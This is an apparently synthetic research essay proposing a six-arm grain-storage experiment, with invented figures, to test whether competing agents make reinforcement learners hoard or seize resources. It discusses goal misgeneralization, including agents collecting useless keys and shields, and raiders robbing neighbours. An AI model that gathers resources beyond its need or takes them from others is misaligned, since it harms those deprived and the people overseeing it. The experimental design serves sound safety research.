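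The programs keep separate estimates for every situation they can observe. An extra agent can be in any of nine cells, so adding one can multiply the number of situations by up to nine. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues had also tuned the programs' settings on the solitary version. With rivals present, the programs had barely learned to gather, so their scores alone are not enough to conclude that rivals discourage gathering.

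The timing of a comparison also matters, because a lone learner can overharvest for a long time before it learns restraint. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) trained an agent to chop trees that regrow faster when more are left. Once it became good at chopping, it usually cut down every tree, and it earned almost nothing for a long time before it learned to leave some standing. The twelve agents in the commons game went through a similar collapse and recovery, so a single measurement of either might fall at its lowest point.

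### An experiment with six arms

The proposed design below is meant to hold these things constant. Its figures are invented. Each agent has a field and a bin, and needs one sack of grain per season. Eating that sack earns 1 point, and eating more earns nothing. Keeping a sack in the bin subtracts 0.05 points per season, so needless storage lowers the agent's score. Every field yields an average of two sacks per season in every arm of the experiment.

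| Arm | Harvest per agent | Other agents | Losses from the bin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 2 sacks every season | None | None |
| Shortage | 4 sacks or none, with equal chance | None | None |
| Replay | 4 or none | None | Copied from a run with learning rivals |
| Frozen rivals | 4 or none | Trained rivals that no longer learn | Raids |
| Learning rivals | 4 or none | Rivals that keep learning | Raids |
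| Partners | 4 or none | Learning partners with a shared reward | Food that partners take |

A patient agent does best by filling its bin to three sacks after each good harvest in the shortage arm and storing nothing in the steady arm. In the shortage arm, it eats the third sack only if three harvests in a row fail, which has a 1 in 8 chance after a good harvest, so that sack is worth 0.125 points. The agent loses about 0.088 points on average by storing the sack until then or until the next good harvest. A fourth sack would be worth 0.063 points, less than the 0.094 the agent would lose by storing it.

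The map is the same size in every arm, with one field per agent. In the solitary arms, harmless animals replace the missing agents, so a lone learner has to track as many moving things as a learner in the other arms. The experimenter tunes the learning settings separately for each arm, with equal effort, and gives every agent the same amount of training. All the fields in a world fail together. Otherwise, partners could store less than a lone agent simply because one could feed the other when its field failed.

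The frozen rivals follow fixed rules, so that arm is still single-agent training. But rivals saved at the end of a run are already skilled raiders, and a beginner might lose everything before it learned how to use a bin. The experimenter can instead save the rivals at intervals and introduce the versions in order, so that they improve on a schedule regardless of what the new agent does.

### Replaying the losses

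The replay arm uses a method from psychology called a yoked control. Suppose Ana and Ben each keep a jar of sweets for a week. Ana's brother steals from her jar, mostly when she leaves it unguarded. Whenever he does, an experimenter immediately removes the same share of Ben's sweets. Only Ana can reduce her losses by guarding her jar. If the two children save about the same amount, the losses are probably enough to explain how much they save. If Ana saves more or less than Ben, the reason may be how her brother responds to her.

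*Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* (Schulz, 2026) recounts the best-known yoked experiment, which used pairs of dogs. One dog in each pair could end electric shocks by pressing a panel, while its yoked partner received the same shocks but could not stop them. A day later, the dogs that had control learned to escape shocks by jumping a barrier, but most of the yoked dogs did not. In 1964 the psychologist Russell Church pointed out that such designs are flawed because the two animals are different individuals, and the timing of the shocks fits the animal that controls them better than it fits the other.

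Schulz avoids this flaw by yoking two copies of one small language model. The grain experiment can do the same by giving each replay agent the starting weights of an agent from the learning-rivals arm. Whenever that agent was raided, the replay agent loses the same share of its bin at the same point in training.

The solitary agent should receive only its twin's losses, not the rest of its twin's experience. In *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021) trained passive agents on exactly the data that active agents had generated and learned from. The passive agents generally failed to learn the games, apparently because they misjudged actions that were rare in the data and could not try them out. A solitary agent trained on all of its twin's experience would therefore learn poorly, and might store little for that reason alone.

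The order of the losses may also matter, since raids probably grow as rivals improve. *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL* (2025) compares an agent that receives another agent's data in the original order with one that draws at random from the final collection. To check whether order matters here, some replay agents could similarly receive their losses in shuffled order.

Twins can behave differently even when they are yoked. In Schulz's first experiment, the copies whose rewards depended on their answers gave the rewarded answer in 4,039 of 4,096 rounds, while their yoked twins gave it in 634. A replay agent may likewise never practise guarding, because guarding does nothing for it, and this lack of practice could explain part of any difference in storing.

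### What the competing views predict

If an uncertain future is enough to make agents learn to accumulate resources, agents in the shortage and replay arms should store about as much as agents with rivals, and all of them should store more than agents with a steady harvest. The replay arm is the closer comparison to training with rivals, because losses change how much is worth storing.

If adaptation matters, only the learning rivals should make the agent store more. If it stored just as much more with frozen rivals, that would mean it needs opponents that react to it, but not opponents that learn. Opponents that react can also make the agent store less, as in the earlier two-day example, where raiders took a growing share of larger stores.

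Raids may also make stored resources nearly worthless. Agents with rivals should then store less and seize more than agents in the shortage arm. Replay agents would also store less, but they have nobody to rob. Competition would therefore seem to make agents less acquisitive if a researcher measured only storage, and more acquisitive if they measured only theft.

Partners whose harvests fail together should store three sacks per agent, the same as a lone agent. The experimenter should count the group's total, because it does not matter whose bin holds the grain.

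### Habit or fitting response

An agent that stores five sacks when raiders are around may have good reason to. To test whether storing has become a habit, the experimenter can switch off the agent's learning and put it alone on a new map with a steady harvest and no raiders. The agent needs no reserve there, so anything it stores is excess.

Agents can fail such a test without having had a rival. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. Each key opened one chest, and only opening chests earned a reward. When they moved the agent to mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless.

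Threats can produce a similar habit. Shah and colleagues trained an agent to gather apples while monsters chased it and shields protected it. Its training episodes lasted 25 steps, and monsters were nearly always present. In longer tests, the agent often destroyed all the monsters, then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. An agent trained on episodes of 100 steps, which sometimes saw the world without monsters, hardly did this.

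An agent may hoard when it is safe only because it never trained in safe conditions. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) found that agents in a similar game of keys and chests kept collecting too many keys unless at least about 10 per cent of training levels had more keys than chests. They also let an adversary choose levels where the agent's reward fell furthest below the best possible. When the adversary could calculate that shortfall exactly, the most flexible version of the adversary largely prevented the problem, even if only one level in 100,000 of the original supply had surplus keys. When it had to estimate the shortfall, it did worse than ordinary training. An adaptive opponent can therefore teach an agent to gather less, at least if it chooses the agent's tasks and does not compete with it for resources.

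In the grain experiment, every arm should include the same proportion of safe seasons, marked by a visible sign such as an irrigation channel. The experimenter should also measure the bin before the agent learns anything in the new world. In all eight of Schulz's first pairs, the copy whose rewards had depended on its answers later learned a new task faster than its yoked twin. Agents that had been able to reduce their losses by guarding might likewise drop a useless habit sooner than replay agents.

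### New company

Testing an agent alone cannot show whether it has learned to seize resources from others or exclude others from them. Testing it with its training partners is not enough either, because agents that train together adapt to one another's particular habits. Melting Pot, a set of tests from DeepMind, offers a better approach. In *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021), Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues let agents train freely in each game's physical world, then test them with a "background population" of agents reserved for testing. No agent learns during the test.

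Some tests place a few trained agents in a group made up mostly of strangers, meaning agents they didn't train with, and others place a few strangers among the trained agents. A third kind fills every place with copies of one agent to see what happens if everyone behaves as it does. Agents trained on the group's total reward often did worse with strangers than agents trained on their own reward. Agents from the partners arm might therefore seem generous with the agents they trained with but do badly, or behave quite differently, among strangers.

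For the grain world, the experimenter could train separate populations of raiders, givers and agents that ignore their neighbours. An agent that robs givers is not defending itself. Melting Pot's main score, the tested agents' average reward, would not reveal such robbery, so the experimenter should count sacks stored and sacks taken. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) also suggests recording how the background agents fare, which would show the damage to the neighbours.

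### How many runs, and what a null result means

Agents that train in the same world influence one another, so a run with twelve rivals yields one independent result, not twelve. Schulz likewise counts each pair of twins once, and tests the result by flipping the signs of the pairs' differences in every possible combination. If all n pairs differ in the same direction, only 2 of the 2ⁿ combinations give an average as extreme as the observed one. Eight such pairs give a p-value of 0.008. With three pairs, the p-value can't be lower than 0.25, and getting it below 0.05 takes at least six.

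Many experiments in this field use only a few training runs. Baker and colleagues mostly averaged three runs, and Agapiou and colleagues trained each type of agent three times per game. Three runs can show that a behaviour is possible, but they are too few to establish a modest difference between training conditions. Suppose the difference in the amount stored by paired agents has a standard deviation of one sack across pairs. An experimenter would need about 10 pairs for an 80 per cent chance of detecting an average difference of one sack, and about 34 pairs for half a sack.

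If the arms do not differ significantly, the width of the confidence interval shows whether a sizeable effect can be ruled out. Schulz's yoked copies later gained 0.56 points more than copies that had received no reward training, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.22 to 1.50, so yoking probably did no sizeable harm and may have helped. In the grain world, an interval from −0.3 to 0.3 sacks between the replay and learning-rivals arms would mean that the rivals' responses hardly affected storing, while an interval from −3 to 3 would be too wide to show whether they did.

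A null result also means little unless the agents were able to learn to store. The shortage arm provides a check, since its agents should have about three sacks after a good harvest. If their bins are still empty, they may need more training.
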